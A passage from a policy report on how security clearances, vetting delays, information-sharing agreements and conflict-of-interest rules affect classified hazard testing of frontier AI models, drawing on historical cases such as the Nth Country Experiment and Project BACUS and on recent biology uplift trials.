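The rest of the recovery took until April 2024. In *Vetting better*, UKSV's chief executive, Dreghorn (2024), credits a large increase in staff, help from the tax authority, and simpler procedures such as collecting written testimonies digitally. Dreghorn was describing her own organisation's success, but the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* also reports that performance has improved.

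The government does not publish current processing times. In November 2025, members of Parliament asked what share of developed vetting cases UKSV finished within 95 days and how long each level took on average. The minister responsible, Dan Jarvis, said only that UKSV was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025; *Vetting*, 2025). When asked in April 2026 about the longest waits, Jarvis replied that detailed figures could reveal "the operational thresholds of our security safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

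The 95-day target was still in force in May 2024, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed vetting DV clearance applications* (2024), but UKSV reviews its targets regularly, so it may have changed since. Even if UKSV meets the target, 15 in every 100 applicants can wait much longer, and the Institute for Government warns that developed vetting can take more than six months. The sponsoring organisation may then need time to decide, which took the nuclear regulator an average of 12 days over the previous decade.

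Developed vetting is probably still faster than a US Top Secret clearance, which takes an average of 243 days for a contractor's employee. The comparison is rough because the British figure is a target for most cases, while the American one is an average across all cases.

### UK AISI's vetting rules

UK AISI's vetting requirements depend on the job. Its careers page, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says that some posts need no national security vetting and that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. The strictest rules apply to the chemical and biological team, as four of its recruitment notices show:

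| Post | Vetting | Nationality | UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological team, general notice | DV | Potentially any | 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row |
| Researcher on biological AI models | SC, then DV | Potentially any | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| Senior software engineer, chemical and biological team | SC, possibly DV | British citizens only | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
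| Cyber and autonomous systems team, general notice | Baseline check; eligibility for CTC strongly preferred | Potentially any | None stated |

The general notices are the AI Security Institute's two *Expression of Interest* notices, one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber. The other two are its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* notices.

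The residence rules are inconsistent. A virologist who moved to London six years ago seems eligible under the general notice but probably not under the researcher's advert. The careers page gives different figures again, usually at least two years of residence for a security check and ten for developed vetting. A good candidate could easily read the wrong page and not apply.

UK AISI's cyber team tests unreleased models on practice networks and can recruit for this work without requiring a high clearance, though individual posts may need more vetting. The rules are stricter in Washington, where the government has classified its main cyber benchmark.

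It is unclear how often recruits start before their vetting is complete. The general chemical and biological notice makes appointment conditional on completing developed vetting, which suggests that recruits have to wait. The researcher advert also requires developed vetting but makes appointment conditional only on the security check, so that person could perhaps start between the two. The AI Security Institute's 2025 advert *Research Scientist* made "continued employment" conditional on obtaining developed vetting, which also implies an earlier start. Someone with only a security check could do unclassified and Secret work and occasionally see Top Secret material under supervision.

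UK AISI seems likely to have lost at least one recruit to vetting delays, though no public evidence shows this. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that its candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The target time for developed vetting is more than thirteen times as long. Official guidance also tells applicants not to leave their current job until their clearance comes through, so a scientist may have to turn down other offers for months with no guarantee of being cleared.

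Other employers have also lost recruits during vetting. The National Audit Office found that more and more applicants were dropping out of developed vetting in 2022–23 because they had found other jobs. In October 2025, the member of Parliament for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, said some constituents had lost job offers because of slow clearances (Westminster Brief's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)).

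### GCHQ, the NCSC and Porton Down

UK AISI has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, and works with those agencies to prepare for new threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was on the institute's advisory board in 2024, and GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director in 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August 2026 that the institute had appointed Henry de Zoete, a long-term government adviser on AI, as its director.

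The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, works with UK AISI's cyber team, and the two have published joint work on how defenders can use AI. The natural partner for chemistry and biology is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which runs Porton Down. Dstl became a partner of UK AISI in February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. The advert for the researcher on biological models lists experience at Dstl as an advantage.

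The partners have not published how many specialists they lend or which tests they run together. Developed vetting probably makes cooperation easier, because a vetted biologist at UK AISI can discuss secret intelligence with Porton Down and then design an unclassified test for colleagues to run.

### Why clearances do not transfer

If a British clearance holder runs into debt or acquires a suspicious foreign contact, British officials can investigate and withdraw access. A US agency cannot run that check itself, so it relies on Britain to confirm that the clearance is current. The agency then decides separately what to show the person.

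The British and American governments signed a general security agreement in 1961. Under such agreements, each side protects the other's classified information, uses it only for the agreed purpose, and does not pass it to a third country without permission. Such agreements also match the two sides' classification levels, so that a British official knows how to store an American Secret document. The 1961 agreement does not oblige either government to share anything.

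Markings on a document show whether the United States has agreed to share it. "NOFORN", short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars all foreign nationals from seeing the document, whatever their clearance. A British scientist with developed vetting therefore cannot read a NOFORN report classified only as Secret, but might be able to read a Top Secret report marked for release to Britain. In general, only the agency that produced the information can lift the restriction.

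If the information is releasable, the specialist's employer asks the British authorities to send a visit request, usually through the embassy in Washington. The request lists the specialist's identity and clearance, and the dates, place and subject of the visit. The American host has to approve the visit and confirm the specialist's need-to-know. The approval covers one visit or a series of visits and does not give the specialist a US clearance.

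The US and Britain share nuclear weapons information under a separate arrangement, the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement. They need it because the US Atomic Energy Act limits the release of Restricted Data even to close allies. The act allows the exchange of weapon design information only with a country that has already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which in practice mainly means Britain. Scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment have worked with the US weapons laboratories under the agreement for decades.

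An American who moves to Britain faces the same problem in reverse. A retired US weapons scientist with decades of clearance history would need British vetting to join UK AISI's chemical and biological team permanently, and might fail the residence rule. A temporary visit would be easier if the scientist's clearance were still active and the US government confirmed it. In its advert for the biological models post, UK AISI asks whether applicants are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It may be trying to recruit people whom allies will accept more easily.

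### A British virologist at a US test

Suppose a US weapons laboratory has 30 days to test an unreleased model and wants help from a UK AISI virologist with developed vetting. The laboratory has to find out whether the questions, the model's answers and any intelligence behind the test can be released to Britain. If one essential report is marked NOFORN, officials must get the marking changed, prepare a version without the restricted parts, or leave the virologist out of that part of the test.

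The visit request comes next. Governments often ask for several weeks' notice, so if the request is made after the window opens, the wait could use up most of it. If the material is compartmented, the agency that controls it must also agree to read the virologist in. The laboratory then needs a computer that a foreign visitor may use, because its ordinary classified system may hold files closed to foreigners.

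The United States keeps control of its secrets afterwards, so the virologist cannot freely take the results home. Colleagues in London need US permission and the right British vetting to see them. *National security vetting* lists access to certain foreign classified material as a reason for requiring a security check or developed vetting.

A specialist's employer can matter as much as the clearance:

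| British specialist | Subject of the US test | Main route | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist at UK AISI | Secret intelligence about biological weapons | General security agreement and visit request | Reports marked NOFORN |
| Cyber analyst at GCHQ | NSA's classified benchmark | Long-standing GCHQ–NSA intelligence partnership | NSA may not release the benchmark |
| Physicist at the Atomic Weapons Establishment | Nuclear weapon design | 1958 agreement | The test must fit a purpose that the agreement allows |

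The GCHQ analyst and the nuclear physicist probably have easier routes because their employers already exchange secrets with American counterparts. UK AISI is a much newer organisation inside a civilian department. If it wants its staff to join American tests at short notice, it could arrange standing visit approvals and agree in advance on which test material can be released.

### Australia and Japan

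Australia publishes the kind of vetting times that Britain withholds. AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, took an average of 53 days in the 2025–26 financial year to grant Negative Vetting 1, which allows access to Secret material. The average for the 12 months to late November 2026 was 70 days, which matched the target. Employers can use these averages to plan around the wait and notice when it gets longer. Publishing them also weakens the British argument that such figures would endanger national security, although Britain may be protecting more detailed data than an average.

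Australian clearances normally require citizenship, with waivers only in exceptional cases. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025, will therefore probably have fewer foreign researchers to choose from for classified work than UK AISI.

Japan had no comparable system for economic secrets until May 2025, when its Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information took effect. An older law covered especially sensitive secrets in defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. The new law lets the government classify less sensitive information about critical infrastructure and important supply chains, and clear people in private companies to see it. If the person consents, officials look into their ties to espionage or terrorism, criminal record, drug and alcohol use, mental health and finances. A successful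 assessment normally lasts ten years.

The law could help Japan's AI Safety Institute bring in engineers from private companies, for example to test whether a model can attack a power grid. It would also help allies share such information with Japanese firms. But a Japanese clearance for economic secrets does not give anyone access to an American weapons test, and Japan would still need an agreement with the other country.

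### Joint tests without secrets

The British and American institutes have avoided most of these problems by testing models together without sharing classified material. In November 2024, they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. It covered biology, cyber, software development and the model's safeguards. A joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed the next month.

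In 2025, members of a wider network of institutes, including those from Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and Singapore, also ran joint tests of AI agents for cyber abilities, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in several languages. They mostly used tests that every member could see, and compared how choices such as the number of attempts affected the results. This makes it easier for one country to trust another's findings without repeating all the work.

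Unclassified cooperation still requires access to the model, which the US government restricted at times in 2026. It also cannot settle questions whose correct answers are secret. For those questions, each government can run its own classified test and share only the conclusion, but its allies then have to trust a result they cannot check. UK AISI's chemical and biological team already gives its findings to allied governments, which will find them easier to use if both sides have practised the same methods on unclassified questions.

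## What keeps cleared specialists from AI work?

A cleared specialist almost always needs the consent of the agency that sponsors the clearance to do classified AI tests. That agency usually pays for the specialist's time, decides which secrets the specialist may see, and often controls the room where the work happens. An AI company that wants a week with a weapons designer must therefore persuade both the designer and the agency.

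### Full-time duties and outside work

Most cleared specialists have full-time jobs that their agencies consider more urgent than AI testing. An agency could lend a little of many people's time, but this provides less work than it seems to. If 20 weapons designers each spent 5% of their time on AI tests (both figures are invented), together they would do the work of one full-time person, or about 21 working days in a 30-day test window.

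Cleared federal employees cannot easily work for an AI company at weekends. They often need their agency's approval for an outside job, and they cannot take one that conflicts with their official duties or use classified knowledge in it. A biodefence analyst who advised a company privately would have to rely on the open literature and avoid hinting at anything secret.

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for a government sponsor. Federal rules generally forbid these centres to compete with private firms, and the sponsor decides what outside work they may accept. These limits make such centres attractive to the Federation of American Scientists as independent assessors, but they also mean that a developer cannot simply hire them.

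### Conflicts of interest

US criminal law forbids federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the rule extends to the finances of a spouse and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A government tester who starts discussing a job with Anthropic may therefore have to stop testing Claude.

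Conflict-of-interest rules also make it awkward to move from an AI company to the government. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or options, which can create a conflict even before the employee has a right to sell them. A specialist who joins the government for a few months is unlikely to want to give them up.

Other restrictions last after a person leaves the government. Former employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. If an evaluation counts as such a matter, a former CAISI tester could join the company whose model they tested but could not dispute the result with CAISI on its behalf.

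The law generally allows former officials to help behind the scenes, but some employers are more cautious. MIT's lawyers advise that people who work on a matter during temporary government service cannot work on it when they return to the university. That advice could discourage an academic from spending a month on a government test in their own field.

These criminal laws generally do not apply to contractors' employees, who make up most of the nuclear weapons workforce. Their employers' contracts can impose separate conflict-of-interest rules.

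### Prepublication review

People with access to intelligence secrets usually sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for government review before showing it to anyone without clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government was not arguing by then that the book contained secrets.

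For an AI tester, the writing that needs review might be a benchmark question, comments on a model's answer or a paragraph for a system card. A journal article can often wait several weeks for review, but the same delay could use up most of a 30-day test. Specialists who want to avoid the delay may keep their comments vague, which makes them less useful to the engineers fixing the model.

### Secure rooms

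A facility clearance does not always allow a company to keep classified material on its premises. The company also needs an approved computer system and an approved room, which can take more than a year to get. One agency's approval of the room does not automatically let another agency use it for its own classified material.

The number of suitable rooms at AI companies is not publicly known. Livermore and Sandia's California site, both about an hour's drive from San Francisco, have secure facilities near several leading developers, but the government controls those facilities.

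Running the model on a government system can also limit what its developer learns from an assessment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Defense Department's use of Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or change the model once it is in use. If the department ran a classified hazard assessment this way, Anthropic would learn only what the government chose to share.

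### Lapsed clearances and federal departures

Specialists lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. Their clearance stays on record, and for two years a new sponsor can usually restore access without a full new investigation. After that, they may wait about as long as a first-time applicant. Many federal employees left in the spring of 2025, so their two years will end in the spring of 2027.

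Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said about 317,000 people left the government in 2025 and about 68,000 were hired. Most of those who left probably had no hazard-domain expertise. But CISA, NNSA and the Army's chemical laboratory all lost experienced people, so the departures affected some of the teams that AI testing needs. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

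There is much less evidence that these specialists went to AI companies. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former officials who had led their agencies' work on AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. These officials were not hazard-domain specialists, so the study is a weak guide to what a virologist or weapons chemist would do. Some specialists have surely moved to private employers, but nobody has published a count of those who now test AI models.

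A cleared specialist who joins an AI company without a suitable classified contract can work only from open literature, at least temporarily. They still have years of experience judging which approaches fail, but much of what they know may have to stay secret.

An agency can keep a departing specialist's clearance in use by rehiring them part-time. If it expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year, it can make them a "special government employee". These employees face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules and may keep an outside salary. But someone on OpenAI's payroll would still have trouble taking part in a government test of an OpenAI model, and perhaps of a close rival's model.

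Under one common arrangement for hiring temporary experts, agencies cannot fill staff shortages or have outsiders do the work of regular employees. An agency that has lost half its weapons analysts may therefore be unable to bring one back this way to do the same job.

### Secondments, laboratory contracts and cleared company staff

An AI developer or safety institute has three main ways to get a cleared specialist's help:

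| Route | Who can use it | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Federal agencies, universities, research centres and eligible non-profits, but not companies | Whether to make the loan and when to end it |
| Contract with a national laboratory | Companies and other outside customers | Whether the laboratory may accept the work |
| Company staff with clearances | Companies with a facility clearance and classified work | What the work covers and which secrets staff may see |

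Secondments can go in either direction. Livermore could lend a chemist to CAISI, and a federal agency could lend a biodefence scientist to an eligible non-profit. METR, which evaluates AI models, would probably qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic would not, because the law excludes for-profit firms, including public benefit corporations, which have both a social and a commercial purpose.

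A secondment to a federal agency usually takes three to six months to arrange and can last two years, with one extension of up to two more. The agency and the outside organisation can split the cost in any proportion, so CAISSI could in principle borrow an expert without paying the salary. Either side can end the loan at any time, though the personnel office recommends 30 days' notice, so secondments are least dependable in an emergency, when the usual employer is also most likely to need the specialist.

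Companies can contract with the laboratories. They normally pay the full cost, and the Energy Department must be satisfied that the work will not disrupt its own programmes or compete with private firms. Even if a company can pay, the only suitable designer may already be working on a warhead.

The best-known cooperation of this kind was a partnership rather than an ordinary purchase. Anthropic worked with NNSA and the national laboratories on a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

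A company has more control over cleared specialists' working hours if it employs them itself, but setting this up takes a long time. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department also granted personnel clearances, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

The need-to-know rule limits how a company can use these clearances. An engineer cleared to support Claude on a military network cannot use that clearance to read intelligence on biological weapons for Anthropic's own hazard assessment. For that, a government customer would have to make the assessment part of the classified work. The company also needs a continuing reason to hold its facility clearance, so it can eventually lose the clearance if it loses its classified contracts.

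### Can a dispute cut a developer off?

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

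The dispute soon affected the nuclear agency, NNSA, which told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) linked the dispute to the joint work on the nuclear filter. It is unclear whether that project stopped, or when the paused work resumed.

The Defense Department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth had at first forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government backed away from that wider ban in court, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend concluded in April that the remaining restriction covered only Defense Department work on certain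 sensitive systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, a federal judge suspended Trump's order and one of the designations on March 26, and ruled on August 27 that both were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The other designation stayed in effect. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

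On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

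The dispute did not end government testing of Anthropic's models. CAISI's agreement with the company was still in force in May, and the centre tested the safeguards on Fable 5 in June. The NSA was using Mythos even though its parent department had designated Anthropic a risk. These examples show that the government kept its own access to the models, but they don't show whether Anthropic could still get help from cleared specialists.

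It is also unclear whether Anthropic and its staff still have their clearances. The company is in a weak position because DCSA, which granted its facility clearance, is part of the Defense Department. The cancelled contracts may have removed some of the reasons for its staff to hold clearances, though work for another agency could still justify them.

Anthropic warns in its brief that the surviving designation could also lead an interagency council to consider excluding the company from supply chains across the government. The law concerns what agencies buy, so an exclusion would not obviously forbid a free CAISI test or a laboratory contract that Anthropic pays for. But the Energy Department could still decline to approve the contract, and a cautious laboratory might not seek approval.

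Other developers also have reason to worry. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage experts from openly debating AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". A company that relies on cleared specialists has more to lose from such a debate, because the government can withdraw their help without having to prove that the company's models are unsafe.

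If a developer has a dispute with the government, agencies are likely to keep testing its powerful models because they have their own reasons to do so. They have less reason to lend specialists for the developer's internal assessments, so the developer is more likely to lose help with its own classified work.

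## Can experts without clearances do the job?

Experts without clearances can do most of a biological, chemical, radiological or cyber assessment. They can do a useful part of a nuclear assessment, but they cannot reliably tell whether a model's advice on weapon design is both correct and new. In every domain, they know less than cleared analysts about what particular attackers are trying to do.

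| Stage | Biological, chemical, radiological | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Partly; secret reports on attackers could change the choice | Partly, for the same reason | Mostly; security firms publish a lot about attackers |
| Writing benchmark questions | Yes | Only from public material | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Yes for laboratory work, less well for turning a product into a weapon | Only up to the limit of public knowledge | Yes, except against military networks |
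| Marking an uplift trial | Yes for attacks by amateurs | Yes for theft and smuggling, no for advanced design | Yes |
| Reaching a verdict | Yes for amateurs; with cleared advice for well-funded teams | Not for advanced design | Yes, unless the threshold is secret |

No published study seems to compare how reviewers with and without clearances assess the same AI output. The answers in the table therefore rest on indirect evidence, some of it sixty years old.

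### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state might build the bomb next. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon from published information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965. Under the rules described by the National Security Archive (2025), the weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, and a small country had to be able to build a few of them. The physicists could use the open literature and unclassified computing help, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because a member's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track.

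The work took about three person-years. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory ran a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone could not stop capable physicists from designing a basic weapon, but weaker evidence about anyone else. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also never had to build the bomb or produce its plutonium, and they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

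Their choices may not have matched a real government's either. They picked the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a government might care more about quick results. An expert who plays the attacker in a red-teaming exercise could make the same mistake.

Who evaluated Dobson and Selden's design matters most for AI testing. They believed in the design, but learned whether it would work only after their final briefing at Livermore, when people with access to secret data told them. An expert who reviews an AI model's weapon design using only open literature would likewise need someone with that access to say whether it would work.

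The three physicists had no secret knowledge, but Livermore gave them Q clearances because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the start.

Selden later went to work with Livermore's weapon designers. After almost half a year there, he wrote an epilogue on the experiment from his new point of view for a follow-up report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called. The epilogue may be the closest thing on record to a comparison of one expert's judgement before and after seeing classified information, but the Energy Department has redacted most of the report.

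### The *Progressive* case and classification by compilation

In 1979, the *Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist without a clearance who had read published sources, interviewed people and toured weapons plants. The government said the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

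The case shows that an outsider could put together a description the government thought worth suppressing, but not that an outsider can tell which parts of it are right. Morland published corrections soon afterwards, and readers learned from the lawsuit that the article contained something accurate. Warren himself accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb.

The government also argued that a combination of facts could be secret even if each fact was public, a principle called classification by compilation. For example, the Energy Department's reviewers removed the physicists' bibliography of unclassified publications from the Nth Country records, probably because the list would show a weapons programme which ones to read.

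Compilation complicates AI testing because language models are good at collecting scattered facts. A model could assemble a sensitive account of weapon design from public sentences, and an uncleared reviewer might not realise that the account is sensitive. The reviewer's own notes could also be sensitive if they explain which papers belong together and which to ignore.

The risk of creating classified information is much smaller outside the nuclear domain. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets agencies classify a compilation if it reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not, but it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A virologist who reviews answers for a private company is therefore unlikely to create classified information, but one who does the same work under a government contract could, and might then lose access to their own report.

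### BACUS

Project BACUS tested whether a small team could use goods on open sale to build a plant for producing biological agents. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ran it in an old recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. According to Lowy (2001), in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax*, the team consisted of microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the drug and pesticide industries, and none was an expert in germ warfare. They bought their equipment from hardware stores, catalogues and commercial suppliers, and the project cost about $1.6 million.

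The team produced significant quantities of harmless bacteria related to anthrax within weeks. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the spokesperson confirmed that the project used commercially available equipment and produced only harmless substitutes.

BACUS also tested whether intelligence agencies or the police could detect such a plant from outside. The team ran the plant once in winter and once in summer, with sensors around it. Lowy reports that the plant gave off no significant sign. That account comes from an outside doctor who worked on bioterrorism, and an agency spokesperson quoted in AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) refused to say whether the sensors had found anything.

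This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary industrial skills are enough for the production stage, and therefore that a process engineer without secret knowledge could judge a model's advice about it. The same spokesperson thought someone with no technical background would find the work difficult.

BACUS provides much less evidence about a complete weapon. The team did not process the bacteria into a weapon or try to spread them. Jay Davis, who had headed the agency, said a terrorist could use such a plant to grow enough anthrax to kill perhaps 10,000 people. But he also said the real question was how well an attacker could disperse it. His estimate therefore depends on the steps that experts relying on open literature know least about.

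### The Virology Capabilities Test

Mythos 5.1 far outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed the test's questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge useful to an attacker but not the ability to carry out an attack.

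Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the human score comes from experts who had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question, which they had not seen before. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22.2%.

The experts did better than that figure suggests, because each question lists between four and ten statements and a person has to judge all of them correctly to score. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, then:

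*chance of getting a question with n statements right = pⁿ*

A score of 22.2% corresponds to judging about 69% of statements correctly on questions with four statements, or 86% on questions with ten.

Even so, the best model at the test's launch in 2025 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. The test shows that open-literature experts can write and check hard questions about practical laboratory skill. But a model that outscores most virologists will sometimes give correct answers that a virologist marks as wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably.

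An answer key reduces this problem because its writers can take their time and use their own laboratory experience, but a red-teamer has no key. A clearance would rarely help, since the answers to ordinary laboratory questions are not in classified files.

### Uplift on a screen and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Some used several AI models from 2025, while others had only the internet. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

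| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Experts kept their lead only on the molecular biology test. These comparisons are rough because only ten people took the written tests.

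A trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in summer 2025. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

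The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both trials' results fit that pattern, though they tested different people on different tasks. Both trials used models from 2025, and the review reports that newer ones can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, so neither trial is a safe guide to what a novice could do with the models of December 2026.

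Neither trial seems to have needed secret information. Most of the on-screen results were scored against answer keys, and the bench results were determined by laboratory measurements. Hong and colleagues did consult national security experts, virologists and biosecurity specialists about the design and the risks of publishing.

Their trial also gives a reason to distrust expert forecasts. Before the results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. A grader who estimates whether an attack plan would succeed is making a similar forecast, whether or not the grader has a clearance.

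Amazon's trials depended on such estimates because nobody carried out the plans. Gupta and colleagues called in an extra grader when two experts differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a probability. They also avoided most nuclear secrets by having participants in the nuclear trial plan how to acquire and smuggle nuclear material, without having to design a bomb.

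A control group protects a trial from some of the gaps in its graders' knowledge. Suppose graders give plans made without a model a 20% chance of success and plans made with it 30%. If a secret obstacle would stop half of all attempts in both groups, the true figures are 10% and 15%. The graders are right that the model helps, but they put the gain at ten points instead of five, a difference that could change a verdict under Amazon's rule. The error is more dangerous if the model helps people get past the obstacle. The true figures are then 10% and 30%, so the gain is 20 points, twice the graders' estimate.

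### Does skill come with a clearance?

Some of the most important knowledge is tacit, and a clearance does not provide it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic argument about tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design in a 1995 article. Designers rely on judgement that they learn from experienced colleagues and from comparing their predictions with test results. Documents do not fully capture this judgement, so a country that stopped designing and testing weapons could gradually lose the ability to make them, which MacKenzie and Spinardi called "uninvention".

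The Nth Country physicists managed without experienced colleagues, which seems to count against this argument. But they produced only a paper design, and a working bomb also requires skilled engineering. Frank thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. Even state programmes struggled to move a process from one site to another, and secrecy made this worse by separating people who could have helped each other. A small group in hiding would have the same problem with fewer people and less money.

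If they are right, a model that only provides written instructions is less dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be making tacit knowledge less of a barrier, but they tested only work on a computer. The laboratory trial gives the idea limited support. The researchers had thought growing cells would depend on skills usually learned from a mentor, but it proved easier than expected for both groups. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may pass on some skills that text does not.

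Skill and clearance usually go together in nuclear weapons design but often don't in biology, so a company that treats a clearance as proof of expertise could choose the wrong person to review AI models.

### What outsiders cannot know

An expert who knows only the open literature cannot always tell which published claims are wrong. The problem is worst in the nuclear domain, where errors can survive for decades because cleared people are not allowed to correct them in public. AI models learn from the same publications, so an expert may agree with a model's answer because both have learned the same error.

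If the model repeats a published mistake, the reviewer will overstate the danger, because an attacker who follows the model's answer will fail. It is worse if the model works out the correct answer and the reviewer rejects it because it contradicts the literature. Biologists can often settle such a disagreement with a safe experiment, but no safe experiment can settle one about a bomb.

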